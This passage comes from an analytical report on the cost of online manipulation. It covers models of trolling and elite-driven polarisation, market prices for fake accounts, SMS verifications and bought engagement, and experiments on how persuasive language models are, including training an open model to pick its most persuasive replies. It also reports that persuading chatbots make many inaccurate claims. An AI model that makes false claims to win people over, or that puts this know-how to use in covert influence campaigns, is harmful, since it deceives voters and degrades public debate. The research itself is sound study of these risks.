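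That belief falls to 60% when a is one half. The sender therefore replaces only half of the posts, even though replacing more would be free, because the voter would ignore favourable posts altogether if it replaced any more. An incompetent government gets this voter's support 60% of the time, up from 20% without trolls.

Denter and Ginzburg prove that, in general, more precise genuine information helps the sender. If genuine posts are right 90% of the time, a favourable post is more convincing, so the sender can replace 60% of genuine posts with fake ones before the voter ignores the posts, and an incompetent government gets support 64% of the time. They also find that a polarised electorate is harder to manipulate. A voter who needs to be 75% sure, for instance, ignores the posts once trolls write more than one in eleven. The sender shows voters who already lean towards the government fake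 posts against it, so that they trust genuine criticism less.

All this depends on the sender choosing a share of fakes and sticking to it. Once voters believe favourable posts, the sender would like to add a few more fakes, and voters who expect that will discount the posts further. The party in the letters example could not commit to a share, and when letters cost one cent each, its letters made the count worthless.

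Edmond and Lu (2021), in *Creating confusion*, study a politician who can't commit either and who wants citizens to make badly informed decisions. The citizens are rational and allow for the politician's motives, so on average they are right. Manipulation still harms them because it makes their beliefs less precise. Suppose noise from holiday flats usually stands at 50 on some scale, and the politician's slant halves any difference from 50. When the true level is 70, people see reports centred on 60. Citizens who know about the slant double the reported difference from 50, which gets them back to 70 on average. But this also doubles every error in the reports, so a reading that is off by 5 becomes a belief that is off by 10.

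In an earlier version, Edmond and Lu (2018) argued that social media makes citizens' information more precise but also makes manipulation cheaper. The net effect depends on how far the cost falls. If it falls far enough, the politician gains and citizens are worse off despite their better information. If it falls only a little and citizens are well enough coordinated, manipulation backfires, and the politician would be better off unable to manipulate. In the contest, by contrast, the level of cost did not affect the odds. However, citizens in the model know exactly what the politician has to gain, which is a strong assumption when they are reading posts written under false names.

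Language models could also make it cheaper to check claims. But in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), cheaper checking leads the persuader to choose a less informative message, because a vague claim avoids the scrutiny that a clear one attracts.

### Keeping the public divided

A government that expects to persuade the public again next year has a reason to care where it leaves opinion this year. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what a ruling elite would do if it could pay to move public opinion. The elite can carry out only whichever of two policies has the support of at least half the public, and the policy it wants may change between periods as circumstances do. The cost of moving opinion is convex, so a shift of twenty points costs more than twice as much as a shift of ten.

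In the last period, the elite has no later periods to consider. Suppose it gains 1 from getting the policy it wants, and moving a share x of the public costs kx². If a majority already supports that policy, the elite does nothing. Otherwise it raises support to exactly one half, as long as that costs less than 1, so it will move opinion by at most 1/√k. With k = 25, that is 20 percentage points, so the elite can get any policy it wants that has more than 30% support. With k = 4, it is 50 points, so the elite can get any policy it wants.

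Now suppose it is one period earlier and 65% of the public supports the policy that the elite wants today. Suppose also that k is 25, and that the elite is equally likely to want either policy tomorrow and cares about tomorrow as much as today. If the elite leaves opinion alone, it spends nothing today but has a one-half chance of having to move opinion 15 points tomorrow at a cost of 0.56, so its expected cost is 0.28. If it instead spends 0.06 today to lower support for its own policy to 60%, its expected cost tomorrow is 0.125 and its total is 0.19, so it spends less by weakening its own majority.

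Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that it moves opinion toward one faster when persuasion is cheaper. If support for a policy is 80% and the cost parameter k is 25, the elite leaves support there because undoing such a large majority is too expensive. If k is 4, it lowers support to 70%, or straight to 50% if it currently wants the unpopular policy.

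When two elites that want opposite policies take turns in power, the one in office has to consider that its successor can also easily move an evenly split public. With k = 25, the successor won't find it worthwhile to overturn a majority of 70%, so an elite that starts from 65% support pushes it up to 70% instead of down to 60%. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-lock" regions. They deter the successor from trying to change opinion, although the elite that built the majority may itself want the other policy by then.

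As persuasion gets cheaper, the majority needed to be safe from reversal grows until no majority is safe. At k = 9, a majority is safe at 83%, and our elite still finds it worth paying for. At k = 4, only unanimity is safe, and below that the successor can overturn even a unanimous public. When Kunievsky solved the long-running version numerically, high costs left large regions where neither elite moved opinion, while low costs led to an even split. So whether a fall in cost divides the public depends on where the cost starts, how far it falls, and whether the elite expects to lose power.

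Polarization here means only how evenly the public is split. A 50-50 split over a tram line counts as maximally polarized, while a 90-10 split counts as barely polarized even if the majority hates the minority. Kunievsky notes that researchers also use the word for hostility between groups, which can grow while opinions stay the same. The model therefore does not predict that AI will make people angrier with each other.

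The model also assumes that opinion moves only when someone pays to move it, and that the public never suspects manipulation, unlike the citizens in Edmond and Lu's model. Language models enter only as a lower k, as radio or a new school curriculum would. If the elite persuades through advertisements like the one in the first section, free text lowers k by about 2%, and the most the elite will move opinion rises from 20 points to 20.2.

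## Prices of fake accounts and engagement

The models in the last two sections used prices for fake posts and accounts that were invented or estimated from job advertisements. Sellers in the influence market publish real prices, and researchers have collected them for more than a decade, often by buying from the sellers.

Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, tracked 27 merchants of fake Twitter accounts for ten months and bought about 120,000 accounts at a median price of 4 cents. Stringhini and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Green*, studied shops that sold followers. Some supplied fake accounts, and others ran a kind of pyramid scheme in which customers who didn't pay had to follow those who did. Cresci and colleagues (2015), in *Fame for Sale*, bought 1,000 followers from each of three shops to test detection software, for a total of $46, or about 1.5 cents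 per follower.

The trade became widely known in 2018, when the New York Times published *The Follower Factory*, an investigation of the American company Devumi. Devumi had supplied its customers with more than 200 million Twitter followers from a stock of about 3.5 million automated accounts, so each account followed nearly 60 customers on average. The Times paid $225 for 25,000 followers. At the time, Devumi charged $17 for 1,000 followers, while a wholesaler charged a little over a dollar. Researchers at NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, were struck by how openly the industry operated.

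### From a phone number to a thousand likes

Fake likes usually reach the buyer through a chain of sellers. Most platforms text a code to anyone who opens an account, so the chain starts with phone numbers. Some vendors sell the use of a number for long enough to receive one code, a product called an SMS verification. Others sell finished accounts. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2025) counted 38,253 accounts on five platforms that advertised accounts for sale between February and June 2024. Operators with large stocks of accounts then sell likes, views, comments and followers by the hundred or the thousand. Customers mostly buy these in packages from resellers' websites, which traders call SMM panels, for social media marketing.

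Nevado-Catalán, Pastrana and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of fake social media engagement services*, collected the listings of 58 panels every day from March to August 2020. They sorted 2.8 million entries into about 61,000 offers covering 59 platforms. Customers could choose the speed of delivery and the quality, country and gender of the accounts. Prices for the same service varied widely between panels. Some panels copied another panel's description, including its spelling mistakes, and changed only the price.

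Nevado-Catalán and colleagues conclude that the sellers don't know what their services are worth. Customers may not know either, since they can't inspect the accounts before they pay and the panels often close. Most of the 343 panels on a 2018 list had closed by the time the study began or went offline within weeks. One panel's price is therefore weak evidence of the market price.

### The price of a verification

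The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which began publishing in July 2024, tracks the price of the SMS verifications used to register fake accounts. A University of Cambridge team identified seventeen vendors of these verifications, ranked them by web traffic and chose from the top ten. Every day, a script collects each chosen vendor's price and stock for every combination of platform and country. The index covered 546 platforms in 198 countries and territories at launch, according to its *Methodology*. Four vendors supply the prices at a time, with others in reserve.

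In December 2025 Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues published an analysis of the first year's data in *Science*. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices by country and platform. Verifying an account cost $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US. It cost $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. The global average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The index weights its averages by stock, so countries with the most numbers for sale count most. The price for a particular country and platform can be far from either average. According to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025), a US number cost about $3 for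 WhatsApp and $0.08 for X.

In the letters example, the legislator could fully trust the count only if each fake letter cost more than $2.22. Japanese and Australian phone numbers cost more than that, as does a US number for WhatsApp. At the average US price, ninety verifications cost $23, or about $0.26 each.

The price of a verification is a poor guide to what it cost to supply. Dek explains that a single SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the cost of the card from the apps in highest demand and then profit from all the others, so a verification for an obscure app can sell for almost nothing.

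List prices also don't account for failed verifications. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large provider's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If the buyer pays for failures, a 26-cent verification costs $1.24 per working account from the first provider and about 29 cents from the second. The index measures the price of a throwaway account whatever its use, and some buyers have nothing to do with influence. One vendor told Reuters that it was a legal company serving software testers, marketers and people who want to keep their number private.

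### Before an election

The Cambridge team looked at prices for eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections, held between summer 2024 and summer 2025. In countries about to vote, verification prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The team found no link between elections and prices for platforms like Facebook and Instagram.

Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp tie each account to a phone number that other users can see, which reveals the account's country. Anyone who wants to pass for a local voter therefore needs a local number. On Facebook, as team member Jon Roozenbeek points out, an account registered in Russia can post about American elections and most users will never notice. A campaign aimed at one country can buy its accounts wherever they are cheapest, so it doesn't increase demand for that country's numbers. Facebook's reach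 also keeps demand for its accounts high all year.

At the global average prices, the increases come to 11 cents for Telegram and 15 cents for WhatsApp. Buyers may still have bought many numbers, because heavy buying hardly raises the price if vendors can easily supply more. The prices don't identify the buyers, and fraudsters and ordinary party workers may also want more local numbers in an election month. But the increases appeared on the two platforms where a foreign number would be a handicap, as one would expect if the buyers wanted to look local.

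### What €252 bought

The index covers only the phone numbers used to verify fake accounts. The centre in Riga has bought fake engagement six times since 2019, mostly for its own harmless posts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) gives €252 as the cost of two different tests in the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025.

In one test, the researchers published 126 posts on seven platforms and bought engagement for them from ten providers. They received 99,045 units of engagement, made up of 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, and identified 30,011 accounts that had delivered them. In the other test, they ran ads on five platforms from fake accounts and bought comments on the ads. The ads cost €130 and drew 206,234 views and 200 likes. The 17,442 comments cost €121.

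The second bill comes to €251, so the €252 is almost certainly the cost of the advertisements. The best evidence for the price of the 99,045 units is a list of ten cryptocurrency payments, one to each provider, that totalled about $230, or roughly €200. That works out to 0.2 euro cents per unit, or 0.25 if the €252 was in fact the price of the units.

Views of the advertisements were even cheaper, at 0.06 cents each, although they came from the platforms' own advertising systems. The advertisement in the first section cost 4 cents per person reached. The two prices are for different things, since a platform may count a view when an ad has barely appeared on the screen, and fewer than one view in a thousand led to a like.

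NATO StratCom COE spent €300 on fake engagement in its first round of purchases in 2019. It spent the same in 2020, when it also boosted posts by two US senators. The Tribune's *Social media manipulation affects even US senators* puts the 2020 purchase at 337,768 likes, views and shares. *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* (Fredheim, Bay and colleagues, 2023) provides the 2022 figures. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024) provides the 2024 figures, and the latest report has the same title.

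| Year | Spent | Units received | Share that were comments | Price per unit, euro cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €300 | 54,380 | 6% | 0.55 |
| 2020 | €300 | 337,768 | not known | 0.09 |
| 2021 | €279 | 114,061 | 1% | 0.24 |
| 2022 | €168 | 27,309 | 4% | 0.62 |
| 2024 | €58 | 24,258 | 5% | 0.24 |
| 2025 | €200 to €252 | 99,045 | 18% | 0.20 to 0.25 |

The last column varies mostly because the mix of engagement changes. In 2021, four-fifths of the engagement NATO StratCom COE received was views, the cheapest kind. The 2022 and 2024 rounds are more similar in size and mix, and the price per unit fell by about 60% between them.

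### Comments and likes

Comments used to require human writers, so cheap AI text should affect their price before the price of likes or views. In autumn 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A comment cost 5 cents, fifty times as much as a like. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk found that comments were still several times more expensive than likes or views in 2024, and attributed this to the labour they involve.

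By 2025 a comment cost much less. If the whole €252 had gone on the 17,553 comments, and the likes, shares and views had been free, each comment would have cost 1.4 cents, which is an upper limit. The comments on the advertisements cost 0.7 cents each. The two tests yielded suspiciously similar numbers of comments, and if the counts overlap, only the lower figure is sound. That figure also makes the sellers' prices look low, because most of those comments must have been on Instagram, a cheap platform where providers delivered more than three times what the buyers had ordered. Even so, the price of a comment has likely fallen by two-thirds or more since 2022.

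Language models may not account for all of the fall in comment prices. Musser's lowest estimate for a post by a hired Russian writer was 6 cents, so the 5-cent comments of 2022 can't have contained much original writing. Many were probably stock phrases, and the labour went into posting them. Automated posting would have cut that cost even without language models. Language models add variety and relevance at the same low price, but a count of comments doesn't measure either.

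A cheap model writes a comment for about 0.007 cents, roughly 1% of the 0.7 cents that a bought comment now costs. The rest pays for the accounts, the posting and the seller's profit, so cheaper text would barely lower the price.

### How often an account works

In the 2025 test, each identified account delivered about three units on average. At 0.2 to 0.25 cents a unit, the seller earned less than a cent per account from the whole order. An ordinary Facebook account costs 8.6 cents and a YouTube account 6.7 cents, so sellers can recover the cost of most accounts only by using them for many customers.

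NATO StratCom COE tracked the accounts from its own orders and found them promoting cryptocurrency schemes, influencers, online shops and occasionally politicians. In 2019 it estimated that over 90% of purchased engagement served commercial purposes. The accounts from its 2025 order followed Indian politicians on Facebook, reposted criticism of the Biden administration on X, and boosted videos and posts praising China's military on several platforms.

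Judging by prices in this market, a forger can seemingly spread the cost of a fake Facebook account over at least ten uses, a figure the second section left open. A political customer pays only a small share of the account's cost, and cryptocurrency promoters cover much of the rest.

Accounts that platforms trust to run advertisements cost much more than ordinary ones. According to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, the centre paid €12.93 for an advertising-ready account on YouTube, nearly 200 times the price of an ordinary account. It paid €3.59 on TikTok, where an ordinary account cost 7 cents, and €1.44 on Facebook, where an ordinary account cost 9 cents.

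### What removal does to prices

Fredheim and colleagues treat price as a measure of enforcement. When a platform deletes fake accounts, the providers have to replace them or rewrite their software, and they pass the cost on to customers. Rising prices would then be a strong sign that a platform is fighting manipulation well.

The 2025 round allows a rough check. The table shows the average price of an ordinary account, the share of delivering accounts that had disappeared five weeks after purchase, the share of purchased engagement that had disappeared after four weeks, and the price of a standard basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 100 followers and 1,000 views. The basket prices are from PPC Land.

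| Platform | Ordinary account, euro cents | Accounts removed | Engagement gone | Basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 57% | €12.08 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 44% | €12.05 |
| VKontakte (Russian network) | 71.5 | 96% | 30% | €3.52 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 21% | €2.73 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 17% | €2.36 |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 16% | €1.73 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 0% | €1.41 |

The last two columns rank the seven platforms in the same order. Fake engagement costs more on platforms where more of it disappears, as the enforcement theory predicts. The match is slightly less neat with the other figure that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give for TikTok, 32% instead of 17%, which would move it from fifth place to third. Seven platforms are also too few to rule out that customers simply want engagement on X and YouTube more.

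Account prices don't follow the pattern. X removed 82% of the accounts, and its accounts are among the cheapest. TikTok removed 4%, and its accounts cost more than five times as much. One reason may be that buyers pay less for accounts that won't last. Strict policing after registration would then lower the price of accounts but raise the price of likes, since the provider needs more accounts to deliver them. Obstacles at registration would raise account prices. VKontakte, which only lets people register through its mobile app, has by far the most expensive accounts.

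Platforms don't always remove a fake account's engagement when they delete the account. VKontakte removed nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of their engagement, and Bluesky removed over half the accounts but none of the engagement. Post counts on these platforms would still include most or all of the fake engagement, although whether the counts affect readers is a separate question.

The centre avoids politics in its own posts for ethical reasons. Platforms have told the centre's researchers that they focus on content likely to do harm, so engagement bought for a political lie might disappear faster than these figures suggest.

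### Why accounts became dearer

Between 2024 and 2025, account prices rose on every platform the centre priced in both years. The largest increase was on VKontakte, followed by YouTube and TikTok. In the previous two years, most account prices had fallen, and the price of accounts on X had dropped by more than three-quarters. Text kept getting cheaper throughout. If campaigns were running short of accounts that pass for people, account prices would be expected to rise or hold steady while comment prices fell, as described in the first section.

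Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mostly credit enforcement, and they have some evidence. In 2025, the platforms removed an average of 50% of the accounts that delivered the purchases, compared with 13% to 15% in 2024, depending on which of the two reports one uses. Delivery also slowed, with about 76.5% of the order arriving within 72 hours in 2025, compared with about 96% in 2024.

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the average counts every platform equally and VKontakte went from 2% to 96%. Without VKontakte and Bluesky, which is new to the test, the average rose from 18% to 40%. The researchers also waited five weeks instead of four and placed an order four times as large. In 2024 Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk suggested that their purchases went undetected because they were small. A bigger order may be easier to spot even if the platforms' systems haven't changed.

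Demand could also raise the price. If a model can give each account its own opinion and manner, accounts become more useful and buyers should be willing to pay more for them. Sales volumes would separate the two explanations, because stricter enforcement should reduce the number of accounts sold and stronger demand should increase it, but nobody publishes sales figures. The Cambridge index records stock, which can shrink either because sales are high or because supply has fallen. The closest thing to sales data is the cryptocurrency wallet of one Russian provider. Its receipts were very high in the election year of 2024 and dropped sharply afterwards, which doesn't suggest a rush of new customers, though this is only one wallet of one firm.

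Part of the rise may come from a change in method. The centre used the lowest price it could find in 2022 and 2024, and the average across three markets in 2025. If three sellers ask 4, 8 and 12 cents, the lowest price is 4 and the average is 8, so the new method alone would double the figure.

The centre recorded the minimum price of an SMS verification in both years. That price rose for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, fell for VKontakte and X, and stayed the same for TikTok. VKontakte accounts became much more expensive even though verifications became cheaper, so something else must have made the accounts scarce, probably the removal of 96% of them. For YouTube, account and verification prices both rose and removals went from 2% to 55%, which also fits enforcement. For the other platforms, there is too little evidence to tell whether account prices reflect enforcement, demand or the change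 of method.

Over a longer period, the price of a fake account has changed by only a few cents. A Twitter account cost a median of 4 cents in 2013, and an X account cost 1.3 euro cents in 2025, after twelve years of enforcement. Neither price is adjusted for inflation.

### How much money is in it

Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit also used the ten payments made in 2025 to try to trace the providers' accounts. It followed four of them to a wallet that it could link to a provider, but lost track of the other six when they entered the pooled funds of payment companies.

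The Russian provider's wallet received the most, about $265,000 between September 2023 and October 2025, or an average of $10,200 a month. At the price the centre paid, that would buy over 4 million units of engagement a month. A UK provider's wallet received about $124,000 in 1,307 payments, an average of $95 each. The other two received $36,000 and $8,000. These are minimum figures, because a provider can open any number of wallets and the investigators could link only one wallet to each provider.

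Fredheim and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the whole industry might be worth a billion dollars. They started from the 1.4 billion fake followers that TikTok removed in the second quarter of 2022, which would have sold for at least €1.9 million. Their own test suggested that platforms caught only about 5% of purchased engagement within four weeks. If that holds for TikTok's followers, sales came to €38 million a quarter, or about €150 million a year. This estimate assumes that somebody had paid for every follower TikTok removed, and the billion-dollar figure adds a guess about sales of all other products and on all other platforms. The four wallets together took in about $433,000 over roughly two years.

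Governments are mostly missing from these figures. Dek says state-level operations are hard to see in the market because they often run their own closed infrastructure, though the Cambridge team suspects some hand part of the work to smaller vendors. A government that owns its phone numbers and accounts doesn't pay market prices, so a rise in them would hardly affect it. The published prices matter most to customers who have to buy everything, such as the landlord trying to win one council vote.

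## Experiments on how persuasive language models are

A campaign that argues with people instead of buying a crowd depends on the persuasion effect. Researchers have measured this effect for language models in experiments with about 150,000 participants. The results range from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the experiments and calculated the effect.

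### What a point measures

Most of the experiments follow the same steps. Researchers recruit people through an online panel such as Prolific, whose members take part in studies for pay. Each participant rates how far they agree with a policy, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign participants either to chat with a model instructed to change their minds or to join a control group, which usually chats about a neutral topic. Everyone answers the question again straight afterwards, and some researchers ask once more weeks or months later.

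Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the conversation. The control group accounts for the drift in answers that happens even when nobody argues. If average agreement rises from 40 to 52 among people who heard the argument and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the effect is 10 points.

Those 10 points are on a 0-to-100 scale, so everybody may have become slightly keener without anyone changing sides. If researchers instead count supporters, 10 points means ten more supporters in every hundred people, which is the measure needed to calculate the cost per changed mind. The same conversation can score very differently on the two measures. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a single open debate with a chatbot moved opinions on universal basic income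 by 0.49 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 12 points on a 0-to-100 scale. When the researchers counted supporters of a payment of $1,500 a month, the debate had shifted the share by 21 percentage points toward the chatbot's side.

### Conversations, messages and advertisements

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest set of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved agreement by 10.5 points on the 0-to-100 scale, while reading a 200-word message by the same model moved it by 6.9. GPT-4o's conversations were also more persuasive than its messages, by a similar margin.

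A conversation changes each person's opinion more than a written message does, but it changes opinions much less per minute, since a 200-word message takes about a minute to read and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Nine people who each read a message change their opinions by about six times as much in total as one person who chats for nine minutes. A chatbot is therefore better value when finding willing people is the main expense, as it was for Chen and colleagues, but not when a campaign can show a short text to many people for almost nothing.

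In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive exchanges on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than one generic message. A three-point gap between the two is easy to miss in a smaller experiment. The topics may matter too, since people have already heard most of the arguments on a famous controversy, so more time with a chatbot adds little.

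A campaign would more often be choosing between a chatbot and an advertisement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the two among Americans in August 2025. On whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, a 30-to-60-second campaign video raised support by 13.5 points and a chatbot raised it by 20.3. These figures measure changes in the percentage of people who support the policy, so they aren't comparable with the 10.5 for GPT-4.5. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the advertisement blank, so the researchers estimated its effect from an earlier experiment, adjusting for differences between the participants. This gave 5.9 points, against 13.6 for the chatbots. The earlier experiment, by Chen and colleagues, had found no difference between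 Claude 3.5 and advertisements. Newer models are one possible explanation for the chatbots' advantage in the 2025 study, but only the immigration result compares the two formats among the same participants.

Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to move. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that backed either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The shift reached double digits when the subject was a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Similar experiments took place around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people in all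 three countries moved towards the candidate they liked less. A landlord fighting a cap on short lets would probably also find opinions easier to move, because few residents will have a settled view.

### What a better model adds

Before studying conversation, several of the same researchers tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) showed 25,982 Americans a short text by one of 24 models, a short text by a person, or nothing. Messages from a model of average size, with 38 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), moved opinion by 5.8 points. Each doubling of model size added about 0.9 points, whether from one billion parameters to two billion or from 150 billion to 300 billion.

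Messages from Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, were not detectably less persuasive than messages from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the best commercial models. This is probably because a short message mainly needs to be readable, stay on topic and argue for the assigned side. The best models already did all three every time, so a larger model could not do them better. The best-fitting curve implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one percentage point more persuasive than one with 300 billion.

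Skill can make more difference in conversation. The gains in this table come from the 707-issue experiments, and most of the starting points come from the later version that *Science* published, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*.

| Change | Effect without it, points | Gain, points | Gain, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 | 52 |
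| Instruction to argue with facts | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32 |
| Training for persuasion, companies' models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15 |
| Personal data about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5 |

The 1.6-point gain from ten times the computing is an average over all the models. Among open models that the researchers gave the same final training, the gain was 1.8 points. Among the companies' own models, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although outside estimates put the two at the same size. It also beat GPT-4.5, which probably took several times as much computing to train. The companies' later rounds of training, which shape how a finished model behaves, evidently matter more than size.

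Anyone with an open model can do some of that training. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate the most successful conversations had almost no effect.

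Drafting twelve replies multiplies a tiny computing bill, but collecting the training conversations costs much more. At the $3.63 per participant that Chen and colleagues paid, 56,283 conversations would cost a little over $200,000. One landlord couldn't afford that, but a firm could spread the cost over many clients, and if somebody published the trained model, later users would not have to pay for the conversations.

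Commercial models from different companies differ somewhat in how persuasive they are. In November 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le had four of them argue with people who disagreed with the model's side. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion toward its side by 16.7 points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7, each give or take about 3 points. The researchers conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their results show only modest changes from one generation to the next. Between August and November, Claude's effect on the minimum wage rose from 15.9 to 16.7 points and GPT's from 11.7 to 14.5, while Gemini's fell from 14.1 to 13.6. The comparison is rough, because the August chatbots argued only against a higher minimum wage and also talked to people who already agreed.

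### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues told models to follow one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling models to provide facts and evidence worked best. Telling them to make moral appeals worked less well than simply telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion.

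*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared language models with people who were paid to change strangers' minds in text chats about ten British policies, with prizes of up to £1,000. Ordinary panel members moved opinion by 4.7 points, the best performers in a three-week persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters who had prepared for about eight hours by 8.3. The models moved it by about 13. The debaters improved to 9.7 after two coaching sessions in which they could practise against the model and see what it would have written in their place.

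The researchers then made the model match the debaters' pace and length, taking about 92 seconds and writing about 50 words per reply. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The model's advantage over experts therefore seems to come from its ability to produce words quickly, which also makes it cheap.

Some of the claims language models make when persuading people are false. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It judged 81% of the claims more accurate than not, but the share was lower where persuasion was stronger. The March 2025 GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when instructed to use facts and 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive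 combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. With that combination, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made it more accurate without making it less persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News. Models seem to make false claims because they run out of true ones when they have to produce 25 claims in a few minutes.

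Listeners don't penalise the errors either. In the contest with debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied, and accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. A client therefore gains nothing by telling a model to lie and loses little if it makes false claims unprompted, at least until somebody checks them. The errors can also favour one side. Vargiu and Nai report that chatbots backing right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those backing left-leaning ones, across countries and models, despite instructions to stick to the truth.

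In contrast to the other results, Chen, Kalla and Le found that the instruction that had worked best in the 707-issue experiments didn't help on average. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect rose from 17.4 points to 20.3, while GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0. The study covered two of the most familiar issues in American politics, so the chatbots may have had few new facts to offer, and the instruction may have led GPT-5 to recite sources instead of answering the person. The researchers also had a model rate the transcripts for ten strategies. Heavy use of sources and numbers showed no link with persuasion, while suggesting an action, such as calling a representative, showed the strongest link. This may be partly because a chatbot is more likely to suggest an action once the person has been persuaded. An instruction that a campaign tunes on one model may backfire on another.

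### Personal data

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, paired 900 Americans with either GPT-4 or another person for a structured ten-minute debate. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a side to defend. Some of the human and GPT-4 opponents also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

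With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side by 81%, compared with a human opponent who had no such facts. The data are consistent with an increase anywhere from 26% to 161%. When GPT-4 and the human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without the facts, its lead over people was too small to distinguish from chance, and people with the facts were no more persuasive than people without them. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the facts was only just statistically significant.

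In the 707-issue experiments, personal data added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods, including training on people's demographic details and their own explanations of their views, and none added more than a point. Argyle and colleagues also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones. Reply length may explain why these results differ from those of Salvi and colleagues, who told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. GPT-4 therefore had to choose its argument, and information about the listener would help with that choice, which matters less when a chatbot can make 25 claims.

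Personal data therefore lowers the cost of changing a mind only if it is very cheap. If it makes the effect 5% larger, it must add less than 5% to the cost of reaching each person. At $3.63 for the person and 5 cents for the model, the data must cost less than about 18 cents per person.

### What is left after a month

Many of the people whose opinions move in an experiment soon move most of the way back. Four studies contacted their participants again.

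| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion*, side experiment on social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Lin and colleagues, as reported by Vargiu and Nai | 1 month | about a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

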